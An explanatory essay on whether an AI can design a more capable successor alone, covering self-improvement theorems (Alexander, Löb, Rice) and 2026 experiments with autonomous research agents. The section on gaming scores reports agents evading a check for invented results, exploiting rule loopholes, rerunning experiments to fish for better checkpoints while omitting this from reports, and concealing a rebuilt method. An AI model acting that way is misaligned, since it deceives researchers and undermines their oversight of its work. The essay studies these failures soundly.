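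Much of this knowledge is missing only because nobody had a reason to write it down, but research with coding agents now records more of it. Liu and colleagues describe such research as "born digital and born textual", because the researcher's instructions, the results and the abandoned ideas all appear in the conversation with the agent and can be kept with almost no effort. When Liu and colleagues gave agents an organised record of the research instead of the usual paper and code, the agents' success at reproducing results rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. On five more open-ended tasks, a record of past failures sped up progress, but it could also keep a capable agent from trying anything very different.

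An AI can recover some unwritten knowledge without asking anyone. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes working programs from AI papers. The agent uses a different method to recover each of three kinds of tacit knowledge identified by Collins.

| Kind of tacit knowledge | Example in AI research | How the agent recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational: authors omit it because they assume readers know earlier work | Which part of an older program the authors reused | It studies the code behind the papers they cite |
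| Somatic: it comes from experience and is hard to put into words | Seeing from a training log that the program is faulty | It runs the program, looks at what happens and makes corrections |
| Collective: a research community shares it as common practice | The usual range for a setting | It looks for patterns across many similar papers and their programs |

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 40 recent papers, and it never spoke to the people who had written them. Its programs' performance differed from that of the official ones by about 10% on average, compared with nearly 35% for the best rival method. When they stopped the agent from learning from its own test runs, the gap grew to about 50%. No other part of the method made as much difference, so the agent gained more from trying things out than from any of its reading.

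This success is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge in general than it seems. Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as what the agent cannot get from the paper alone but can get from the other sources in the table, so their definition excludes anything the agent could not recover. The agent also had the scores that the papers reported and could correct its program until its results came close to them. An AI designing a successor has no published score to aim for, and large training runs cost too much for it to practise on them as freely as Li's agent practised on small ones. Chan and colleagues expected tacit knowledge to matter in overseeing these large runs.

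Conversation may be a poor way to get some of this knowledge, because experts often cannot explain how they make a decision, even when they want to help. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative with mathematics tutors. They gave the language model GPT-4o examples of how expert and novice tutors had responded to children's mistakes, and had it write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then gave novices either these steps or advice that expert tutors had given in interviews. The novices came closer to the experts' level with the model's steps.

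The same approach might work on AI engineers. Their company has a record of which training runs they stopped early, and an AI might use these decisions to infer a rule that the engineers could not state. But Cho and colleagues' experiment doesn't show this, because it was about tutoring. Its improvements also came largely from how tutors phrased their replies. GPT-4o scored the replies, although human tutors rated a sample to check its scores.

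These results count against the view in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), an essay on social science, that AI systems have no access to the tacit side of research. An AI can learn from the traces that people's behaviour leaves. The essay's view is more plausible for some of its examples, such as knowing whom to trust in a field or when the time is right for an idea, because much of what shapes these judgements may never be recorded.

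A more serious difficulty is that an AI may not realise it is missing anything. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that confidently submitted a well-structured program that failed every test. The program broke two unwritten agreements about how parts of the software work together. The agent had never looked for them because nothing it could see suggested they existed. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) reports that 11 of 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* contained ambiguities that kept AI agents from settling on a single way to reproduce the work. These agents could follow clear procedures, but they also often failed to notice when a detail elsewhere in a paper affected the analysis.

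The best argument for dialogue as a source of knowledge is that an engineer who sees a plan can warn that it will break the data pipeline, even though the AI would never have asked. Tests can expose the same fault, as they did for the coding agent, but only if someone has written a test that covers it, and only after the AI has done the work.

### Invention as the work of a civilisation

Some writers think that the question of what one AI can learn misses the point, because no single mind invents much by itself. François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, defended this view in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Mind Matters (2018) quotes his starting point, which is that of the billions of people who have ever lived, none has designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet's argument continues roughly as follows:

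1. People solve hard problems with the help of language, books, mathematics, computers and other people.
2. Civilisation as a whole, and no individual, will therefore create superhuman AI.
3. Such an AI will be one more contributor to civilisation. It will be no more able than a person to design something greater than itself.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries replies to Chiang and mostly agrees with him, summarising his view as the claim that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals.

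In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky objected mainly to the last step of Chollet's argument. He argued that the limits of a single human brain tell us little about the limits of a machine that may be larger, faster and better suited to programming. Otherwise, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build a rocket would show that people could not build one either. Chollet's argument also depends on the premise that a single agent cannot get much further than civilisation has. Yudkowsky thought this had already been refuted by game-playing machines such as AlphaGo Zero, which in three days overtook everything that people had learned about Go.

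Yudkowsky also questioned how much people gain by working together. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains combine inefficiently because speech carries so little information between them. This is weak evidence, since it is one game and Kasparov had learned from generations of other players.

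AlphaGo Zero is better evidence, because it used no human games. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games and determine immediately who won each one. An AI designing a successor has to wait for each training run, and may not be able to tell whether the result is better. Yudkowsky asked what makes building an AI different from winning at a board game, and slow, uncertain testing is a reasonable answer. But testing would be slow whether or not the AI talked with people, so this answer gives little support to the claim that it needs dialogue with them.

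Chollet is right that a mind cut off from civilisation would not get far. One of his examples is a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would never have learned to read. A language model, by contrast, has already learned from civilisation's writing and can use many of its tools. To establish that continual dialogue is necessary, Chollet would have to show that the AI needs people to keep answering its questions.

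The collective view also does not imply that collectives always improve themselves explosively. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who regarded a company like Intel as a superhuman intelligence made of people and computers. Intel's chips help it design better chips, yet its growth has slowed. Vinding adds that even a million times as many software designers would soon run short of chips and energy. The same shortages would hold back a group of AI systems, however well they worked together.

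### AI systems as each other's partners

If invention is collective, the collective could consist of machines. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) come close to this idea in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, where they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together rather than from better individual brains. Language let people build on what others knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions accomplish things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without knowing their role in the wider economy.

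Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI models. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often produce something like a debate in which one voice proposes an answer and another questions it. This became more common when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers, without training them to debate. The researchers report that it helps explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. An agent can now also copy itself, give each copy a different part of a problem and combine the results.

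If this is right, an AI can get some of the benefits of conversation without a second party, human or artificial. It can propose a training method, criticize it from several perspectives and revise it, all faster than people could. But a critic with the same training as the proposer can miss the same flaws.

Evans and colleagues nevertheless insist that people remain involved, mainly for a political reason. They compare AI systems with the branches of a government and argue that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. This is a reason to keep people there to judge and give permission, even if AI systems know everything that people know.

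Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether any machine could keep improving itself without limit. Programs that tried had always stopped improving eventually, and some researchers had concluded that the idea was a fallacy. Hall's strongest counterexample was science. Individual scientists grow old and get set in their ways, but he saw no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn. He argued that if people can build a machine as intelligent as a person, they can also build one that works like the scientific community.

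Hall thought that a lone AI might get stuck at a local maximum. A climber in fog who only walks uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a mountain across the valley. Similarly, an AI that keeps refining one training method may never try a very different one that would eventually work better. A community can explore many methods at once, provided that its members start with different ones.

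He concluded that an intelligence explosion would need a whole community of AI systems, each as capable as a research scientist, so it would start later and more slowly than many people feared. His argument does not require any member of the community to be human. In a theorem by Samuel Alexander, an idealised machine also needs a collaborator, which can be another machine.

Some of the delay that Hall expected has disappeared. In 2007 he estimated that one human-level AI would occupy one of the world's ten or so fastest supercomputers, which made a community of them look very expensive. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but AI systems became good at programming early. A company can also run many copies of a model after training it once, so a large community can follow soon after its first member. In the project that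 Anthropic described in April 2026, a group of Claude agents was already sharing findings and building on them.

But a thousand copies of one model are a poor substitute for a thousand scientists if they all start from the same ideas. Hall's community works because its members have different biases, so someone will eventually look where the others did not. Copies of a model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. If one copy misses an undocumented dependency between two parts of the software, another copy reading the same code may miss it too. Engineers can increase the variety by giving the copies different records and instructions, or by bringing in models from other companies, though even those models have learned from much of the same human writing.

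### What a human partner can add

Human engineers can notice a gap that a group of similar AI systems would miss, because they know things that were never recorded, such as a colleague's offhand warning or a fault that somebody fixed without writing it down. This advantage will probably shrink as AI agents take over more of the experiments. The newest experience will then be in the agents' logs, and an engineer may have to ask an AI why a run failed.

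Collins thought machines would remain unable to acquire one kind of tacit knowledge. According to Taber's (2013) review of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins held that some knowledge belongs to a society rather than to its individual members, who draw on it by living in that society. People use it to judge what a situation calls for. Language models make these judgments far better than most people expected when Collins wrote the book. But what a society regards as helpful or rude changes, and a model that learned from last year's writing may get it wrong. It would need new contact with people, though reading their more recent writing might be enough.

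Other AI systems can only predict what the engineers want, no matter how many systems agree. An AI can save time by asking its peers first, but it has to ask the people concerned when the prediction is uncertain. Its peers also cannot give permission unless people have delegated that power to them.

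## Is there a mathematical proof that a machine cannot design a better one by itself?

Several theorems limit what a machine can achieve when it designs or checks another, but none of them shows that an AI needs people to design a more capable successor. In the one that comes closest, the partner can be another machine. A proof that a machine needs a partner would matter because no progress in AI could overturn it. Without one, what a human partner can add depends on what people have written down and who controls the chips, and both can change.

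### Von Neumann's machines that build machines

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether an automaton, a machine that runs by itself, could build one more complicated than itself. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* he gave a simple reason to doubt it. If machine A builds machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B, plus the parts that read the description and carry it out. So A should be more complicated than B, and each generation should be simpler than the last. But living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simpler ones.

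Von Neumann resolved the conflict by describing a machine that could reproduce. It floats in a reservoir among large numbers of elementary parts, of about a dozen kinds. Besides a set of instructions, it has three components:

- a constructor, which builds whatever machine the instructions describe
- a copier, which duplicates the instructions
- a controller, which sets the constructor and the copier to work, puts the copied instructions into the new machine and releases it

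If the instructions describe these three components, the machine builds another just like itself. The copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them, so they do not have to contain a description of themselves, which would lead to an endless regress.

Such a machine can also build something larger than itself with the same constructor, given longer instructions. If the instructions also describe an extra product, a random change to that part alters the product but leaves the machine able to reproduce. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he wanted the machines to become more complex with each reproduction until they could solve difficult problems.

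This answers the objection that a parent must be more complicated than its child, but it does not explain where better instructions come from. In nature, they come from mutation and selection, without a designer. In AI, the training program serves as the instructions, and much of the finished network's complexity comes from the examples it learns from. A fairly short program, whether written by a person or an AI, can therefore produce something far more complicated than itself.

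### Counting past infinity

A more complicated machine is not necessarily a more intelligent one. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) asked whether an AGI can create a more intelligent AGI. His answer, for idealised machines and one theoretical kind of intelligence, was "Not without outside help".

Alexander measures intelligence with ordinals, which are numbers for positions in an order. They begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they continue beyond the whole numbers, and there is no largest ordinal. The smallest ordinal greater than every whole number is ω (omega). Next come ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and the smallest ordinal greater than all of these is ω·2. A much larger ordinal is ε₀ (epsilon-nought), the smallest one greater than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

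Counting up through the ordinals can go on forever, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, however high it starts. Anyone counting down from ω must first choose a whole number, such as a million, and then has at most a million steps left.

Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs that print other programs. A program is a code for an ordinal if everything it prints is also a code. Its ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

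| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | The code for 0 | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | The code for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that prints "End", then keeps printing its last output wrapped in another "Print" | Codes for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| A program that prints the loop above | The code for ω | ω+1 |
| The same kind of loop, starting from the code for ω | Codes for ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on, forever | ω·2 |

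It can be hard to tell whether a program is a code, because a program that runs forever might print a million codes and then something else. Alexander argues that finding codes for ever larger ordinals takes creativity and an ability to spot and generalise patterns. He therefore imagines an AGI that spends eternity in an empty room, listing every program it knows to be a code. Its rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs on its list. If it recognises codes for all the whole numbers but none for ω or higher, its rank is ω.

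No AGI can list every code. A program that printed all the codes and nothing else would itself be a code, so it would have to print itself. Its ordinal would then have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

### Why the parent outranks the child

Alexander considers only truthful AGIs, which know nothing false, and assumes that they know everything that follows logically from what they know. Suppose that one of them, the parent, creates another without help. Alexander assumes that the parent then knows the child's program. He also supposes that it knows the child is truthful. The proof goes as follows:

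1. Left in the empty room, the child would list all the programs that it knows to be codes.
2. The parent knows the child's program, so it can write a program P that prints exactly this list. P could, for example, simulate the child in the room. The parent only has to write P, not run it.
3. The parent knows that the child is truthful, so it knows that every program on the list really is a code.
4. A program that prints only codes is a code, so the parent knows that P is a code.
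5. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of everything on the child's list, and that is the child's rank.
6. The parent therefore knows a code for the child's rank, so its own rank is higher.

For example, suppose the child recognises codes for ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, but none for ε₀ or anything higher. Its rank is then ε₀. The parent writes P, which prints all the codes on the child's list and is therefore a code for ε₀. Since the parent knows this, its rank is at least ε₀+1.

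The child cannot catch up by applying the same reasoning to itself. If it knew its own program and knew that it was truthful, it would know a code for its own rank, so its rank would have to be higher than itself, which is impossible. The logician Reinhardt had already proved that no machine of this idealised kind can know both.

### Why a series of lone designers must end

If the child designs a grandchild under the same conditions, the grandchild ranks lower still. Since a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, the series must end. This conclusion holds even if rank does not measure intelligence. Alexander (2019) states in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* that there is no infinite series of machines in which each knows the next one's program and knows that the next one is truthful.

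Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no organism can fertilise itself for endless generations without crossing with another individual.

However, the theorem sets no limit on how many generations can come before the series ends. A series could start at rank ω+1, drop to ω, then to a billion, and continue for another billion generations. Rank also has little to do with speed, and Alexander accepts that each machine in the series might be faster and better at solving problems than its parent, so the theorem should offer little reassurance to people worried about an intelligence explosion.

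Two designers working together can avoid the decline. Each writes part of the child's program and keeps it secret from the other. Neither knows the whole program, so neither can write P. If they trust each other, they can both still trust the child. The proof then allows the child to outrank them both but doesn't guarantee it.

This does not support the claim that an AGI needs dialogue with humans, because both of Alexander's designers are AGIs. Their secrecy is also close to the opposite of dialogue. If they told each other everything, each would know the whole program, and the proof would apply again.

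The machines also need different origins. If one machine had created both designers, it might work out the child's whole program from theirs, and the child would then rank below this common ancestor. Alexander speculated that having a wide variety of AGIs would help them keep creating new ones, and that building only one would limit what its descendants could know.

### A child that trusts its parent

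One objection is that an AGI could print a copy of itself, which would rank as high as the original. Alexander correctly replies that the parent could not know that the copy was truthful, since it would then know that it was truthful itself. But this reply also shows that the theorem rules out little, because the parent has still built a machine as intelligent as itself without help, and lacks only certainty that the machine is truthful.

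A parent that knows its own program can make a child better than itself by copying that program and adding one belief, that every program on the parent's list is a code. The belief is true because the parent is truthful. The child can now write a program that prints the parent's list, and it knows that this program is a code. By Alexander's own reasoning, the child outranks the parent.

The child can do the same for its own child, and the ranks can keep rising without a second designer, human or artificial. This is consistent with the theorem because no parent in the series knows that its child is truthful. The improvement is narrow, but it is measured on the scale that Alexander uses.

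So the theorem limits what a lone designer can know about its successor, but not how good the successor can be. In 2019 Alexander presented the theorem as a reason to be sceptical of an intelligence explosion. He argued that a designer aiming for high intelligence would make sure that its successor believed no mathematical falsehoods. But a designer can try to avoid errors without being certain that there are none. Companies routinely release models that they know make mistakes, and an AI could also build a successor that it expected to be better without being sure.

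### How the theorem applies to trained networks

The proof requires the parent to have the child's program, but not to understand how it works. A trained neural network meets this requirement because it is a file that its designer can read. The randomness used in training does not avoid the theorem either. If the parent knows that the child will be one of several possible networks, and that it will be truthful whichever it turns out to be, then the parent outranks all of them.

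The premise of truthfulness fails for language models. They state falsehoods, and Alexander defines rank only for AGIs that don't. Training gives engineers evidence about how often a network is wrong, but it doesn't let them know that the network is never wrong.

A successor can also learn things that its designer never knew. Alexander replies that the designer could be told everything the successor had observed, and the proof would then work again. But that compares the successor with a better-informed designer than the one that built it. In one of his examples, an agent accepts ε₀ as an ordinal because it trusts a mathematics professor. A successor that met such a professor might outrank a designer that never had. A textbook or another machine might serve in place of a human professor.

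Rank is also a poor guide to practical ability. Alexander says that an AGI could be good at solving problems but bad at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures. Since each machine has unlimited time to make its list, the scale doesn't measure speed or resource use. An AI that designed a training method in an hour would rank no higher for its speed than one that took a century.

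Designers can build a program that outdoes them by having it learn things they do not know. The people who wrote AlphaGo Zero could read every line of the program but could not tell what moves it would learn to play, and it became far better at Go than they were. This contradicts the logician Kurt Gödel's remark, which Alexander quotes in a footnote, that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", but it is no counterexample to Alexander's theorem, since a Go program does not deal with ordinals.

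### Can a machine trust the successor it designs?

Alexander assumes that a parent can know that its child is truthful, but there is a well-known obstacle to proving this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in 2013 for machines that act only when they can prove that they should.

Weaver (2013) gives a simple case in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. A machine is allowed to take an action once it has proved a statement A. To save time, it builds an assistant that reasons by the same rules, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine still can't act, because it knows only that its rules can prove A. To conclude that A is true, it would also have to know that whatever its rules prove is true.

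Löb's theorem prevents the machine from establishing this. Let S be any consistent system of rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. The theorem can be written as follows:

If S proves "if S can prove A, then A is true", then S proves A.

S can therefore prove "if S proves A, then A is true" only when it can prove A itself. The machine has to get the proof from its assistant and check each line, even though it already knows that every line will be correct. It cannot fully trust its own reasoning either. A short argument might show that a proof of A exists, but the machine cannot conclude A from that alone, and the proof might be too long for it ever to write out.

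The easy solution in these cases is to let the machine act if it proves either A or that A is provable. Approving a successor that acts independently is harder, because the machine would have to approve every judgement the successor might ever make, and it can't do that even for its own. Weaver suggests letting the second machine prove theorems but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its own program it may rewrite.

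Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless series of machines in which each can justify switching on the next, without their power of reasoning ever falling below a level set in advance. Weaver called these constructions clever but unusual, and offered another in which each machine must meet a standard one level stricter than its predecessor's. The levels must decrease forever, which ordinary whole numbers cannot do, so he gave them no definite values. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that most of the usual models of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and offers two systems of logic that avoid it.

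Löb's theorem therefore makes it hard for a machine to prove that its successor will always reason correctly. It does not stop the machine from building the successor, or the successor from being better. It also does not give people a special role. If an engineer tells the machine that A has a proof, the machine is in the same position as if its assistant had told it.

Today's AI systems do not need proof before they act. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which such agents would keep their properties over time. An AI that is 95% sure its new training method is an improvement can weigh the likely gain against the possible loss and decide to go ahead.

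Even a proof would not make the AI certain about the real world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about an agent's environment depend on assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's memory is reliable, so they are no more trustworthy than statistical estimates. An agent can prove things without relying on observations only in pure mathematics.

### Can a program recognise every improvement?

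An AI might use a program to check each proposed change instead of proving that its successors will always reason correctly. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no checking program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program ever gives a wrong answer. The same is true of any other property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

Jilk used this to argue that an AI has no general way to show that a new version of itself keeps the desirable properties of the old one. It might find a proof for a particular change, especially a small one, but it would then have to verify its method of proof, then its method of verification, and so on without end. People who check programs face the same regress and end it by accepting some method as reliable enough.

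An AI needs to check only the successors it is considering, not every possible program. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI that proposes changes to itself and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each one. They proved that no gate can judge all possible proposals correctly, accepting every real improvement and rejecting everything else.

The proof constructs a proposal that the gate judges incorrectly. Suppose the current AI gives the wrong answer to some question. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and uses it to determine whether the gate will accept the replacement. If so, the replacement gives the wrong answer too, and the gate has accepted something that is no improvement. If not, the replacement gives the right answer, and the gate has rejected a real improvement. Keeping the gate's program secret makes such a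 proposal harder to construct, but the proposal still exists.

Real AI systems can do something similar by learning to predict what an evaluator will approve. But Moser and colleagues do not conclude that self-improvement is impossible. A gate can avoid false approvals if it misses some improvements. For example, the Gödel machine, a design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, rewrites its own program only after proving that the change raises its expected score. Moser and colleagues show that any gate based on proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. This does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, which needs only enough improvements to sustain it.

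Their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a computer program that always finishes with an answer. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional human checks, but this exemption does not show that people judge better than programs. If a computer could reproduce an engineer's judgement, a proposal could contain a copy of the engineer as well as the gate, and the same proof would apply to both. Whether a computer could do this depends on facts about people that the theorems do not settle.

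Even a perfect gate would need a standard for judging improvement, so the AI would still have to learn from people what they want. Moser and colleagues assume such a standard in their model.

### What testing can still do

Tests avoid these theorems because they have a more limited goal. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate that considers a limited number of proposals, and runs each for a limited time, can reliably find one that scores higher within that time, if there is one. The trick proposal no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit.

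A test can also give strong evidence without covering every case. Suppose an AI's current model answers 700 of 1,000 new mathematics questions correctly, and a model trained by a new method answers 800 of another 1,000 drawn from the same source. If the models were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million trials. An AI trying to build a model that is better at mathematics would have good reason to adopt the new method, even though the result doesn't prove that the new model never makes mistakes.

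The test may measure something slightly different from what matters. Moser and colleagues give an example in which every accepted change raises the test score but makes the system worse. The first version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit. Each new version solves one more task quickly but loses the ability to solve another.

| Version | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
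|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 |
| After one change | 1 | 9 |
| After two changes | 2 | 8 |
| After five changes | 5 | 5 |

The loss is invisible within the time limit, even though no version tries to deceive the gate. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss. The AI could run this test itself, without talking to anyone, if it knew that slow answers also mattered.

That still leaves the question of who checks the checker. In the discussion after his 1948 talk, von Neumann observed that if one machine watches another for errors, nobody is watching the watcher, and adding a third machine only moves the problem. He suggested making errors rare instead of trying to rule them out. His example was a machine that makes one error in every 10¹⁰ operations and has to solve a problem that takes 10¹² operations. On average, it will make 100 errors. Now let three such machines compare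 results after every operation and go with the majority. They go wrong only if two err at the same time. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this happening anywhere in the problem is about

10¹² × 3 × (10⁻¹⁰)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or one in 33 million. The calculation works only if the machines make their errors independently, which copies of the same AI model may not do.

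## How well do AI systems do AI research when left alone?

AI agents working alone can improve the code that trains or runs an AI system if an automatic score shows whether each change helped. In 2026 experiments, they did much worse when they had to invent a training method or write a paper for experts to judge. No theorem explains these failures. The agents lacked either ability or information that people could have given them.

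### Improving a program against a score

The simplest way to let an AI work alone is to give it a program and a test, and let it keep the changes that raise the score. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works roughly like this. People supply a first version of a program and a second program that scores it. A language model proposes changes, and the best-scoring versions become starting points for more proposals. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one piece of the code that trains its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. Gemini models had proposed the change, so an AI had made its own successors slightly faster to train.

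The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the same year, applies a similar search to its own software. A coding agent is a language model surrounded by ordinary code, which passes it instructions and lets it read and edit files. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite some of this code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it relies on test scores instead of proofs. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50%.

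In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a set-up in which an agent works on the training of a small language model. *From Paper-to-Agent to AI Scientist* reports that the agent may edit only the training program. Karpathy wrote the instructions, fixed the data and gave every experiment exactly five minutes to make comparisons fair. Each resulting model is scored on how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent can try about a hundred changes in a night. Karpathy reported that in about two days it found some 20 improvements to a program he had already tuned by hand. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

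A more recent project, AIDE², set one agent to rewrite the code of another agent that runs experiments. After eight days the result beat a version that engineers at the start-up Weco had tuned for two years, according to the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*. The table draws partly on a review of such projects by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

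| Project | What the AI changed | What stayed fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms and code | The language models that proposed changes, and the scoring program | Automatic evaluation of each program |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around a language model | The language model and parts of the search | Two sets of programming problems |
| Karpathy's experiment | The training program of a small model | The agent, the data and the time limit | Accuracy in predicting new text |
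| AIDE² | The tools and instructions of another agent | The procedure for testing and keeping changes | Separate benchmarks |

None of these projects retrained the language model that was proposing the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine could get better at rewriting its own code from one round to the next, but only as much as better software could improve the results from the same model. An intelligence explosion would also require improving the model itself. Inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned from text. Since Luna is smaller than Sol, Sol was not designing a more capable successor.

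### A race to train a small model

The AI company Prime Intellect reported a much larger test of the same kind in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026). It made 153 unattended runs with 18 leading models. The task was to train a small language model to a set accuracy in as few steps as possible, where a step is one round of adjustments to the model's numbers. Each agent had a working training program, a rulebook and eight powerful chips, but no internet access. It received a single message, which told it never to ask for input.

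The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in almost nine days, so the share of the gap that it closed was

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 ≈ 82%.

Claude Opus 5 closed 54% in about three days, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36% in six. These figures somewhat overstate the models' typical performance, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after the first day.

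Almost all the models tried similar ideas, but they differed in how they handled chance. The same training program gives slightly different results each time it runs. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed, since a change that was useless before might now help.

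The rulebook slightly overstated this random variation. The agents measured it themselves in 62 of about 100 runs, and most of the best results came from these runs. In 42 runs they also found a second, smaller source of variation that Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned. At least for this kind of knowledge, the agents did better by experimenting than they would have by relying on what the engineers told them.

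No run produced a fundamentally new method. The agents refined Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's numbers that was already in the starting program. People had invented it while working on a similar race, and according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Muon alone cut training time by 21%. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the task or a limit of the models caused the lack of new ideas.

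Agents may also do better than people on a problem that people have not worked on for long. In the April 2026 project by Anthropic, the open problem was how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Engineers supplied two small models, three sets of data and several existing methods to beat. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

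(new model's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − weak teacher's score)

*AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*, a summary of the project, reports 97% for the agents on one dataset and 23% for the best human-tuned method. People also helped by assigning the agents different, deliberately vague directions, because otherwise the agents tended to converge on the same few ideas. This help took one instruction at the start and no conversation.

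### Gaming the score

When a score replaces human judgement, an agent can raise the score without improving anything. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine got around a check for invented results, and that some of the speed-ups AIDE² found were not real. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set a speed record for training an image classifier but also exploited loopholes in the rules.

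Prime Intellect had seen models do this in earlier races, so it tightened the rules. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times, with random starting values it could not choose. A program the agent could not edit checked the average result, which had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect also added an AI monitor that inspected every run hourly, and switched it off after hundreds of reports showed no cheating.

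People still have to put effort into writing a good scoring program and check the winning entries, but the program is written only once, and the total work hardly depends on how many experiments the agent runs. If a person instead needed ten minutes to judge each of the hundred changes that Karpathy's agent tries in a night, judging them all would take nearly seventeen hours. With a scoring program, engineers still judge the work, but the agent doesn't have to wait for them at each step.

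### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder problem, in which Epoch AI asked its agents to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each started with existing code, a strong existing method to beat, and 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars.

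On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that came from violating the spirit of the task. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that the model copied. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 51.5. The agents' records show that they understood this, and Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also exaggerated how new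 their methods were, so researchers had to check everything by hand.

Epoch AI then tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so in its report. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several experiments produced poor results. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result.

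### Research that experts had to judge

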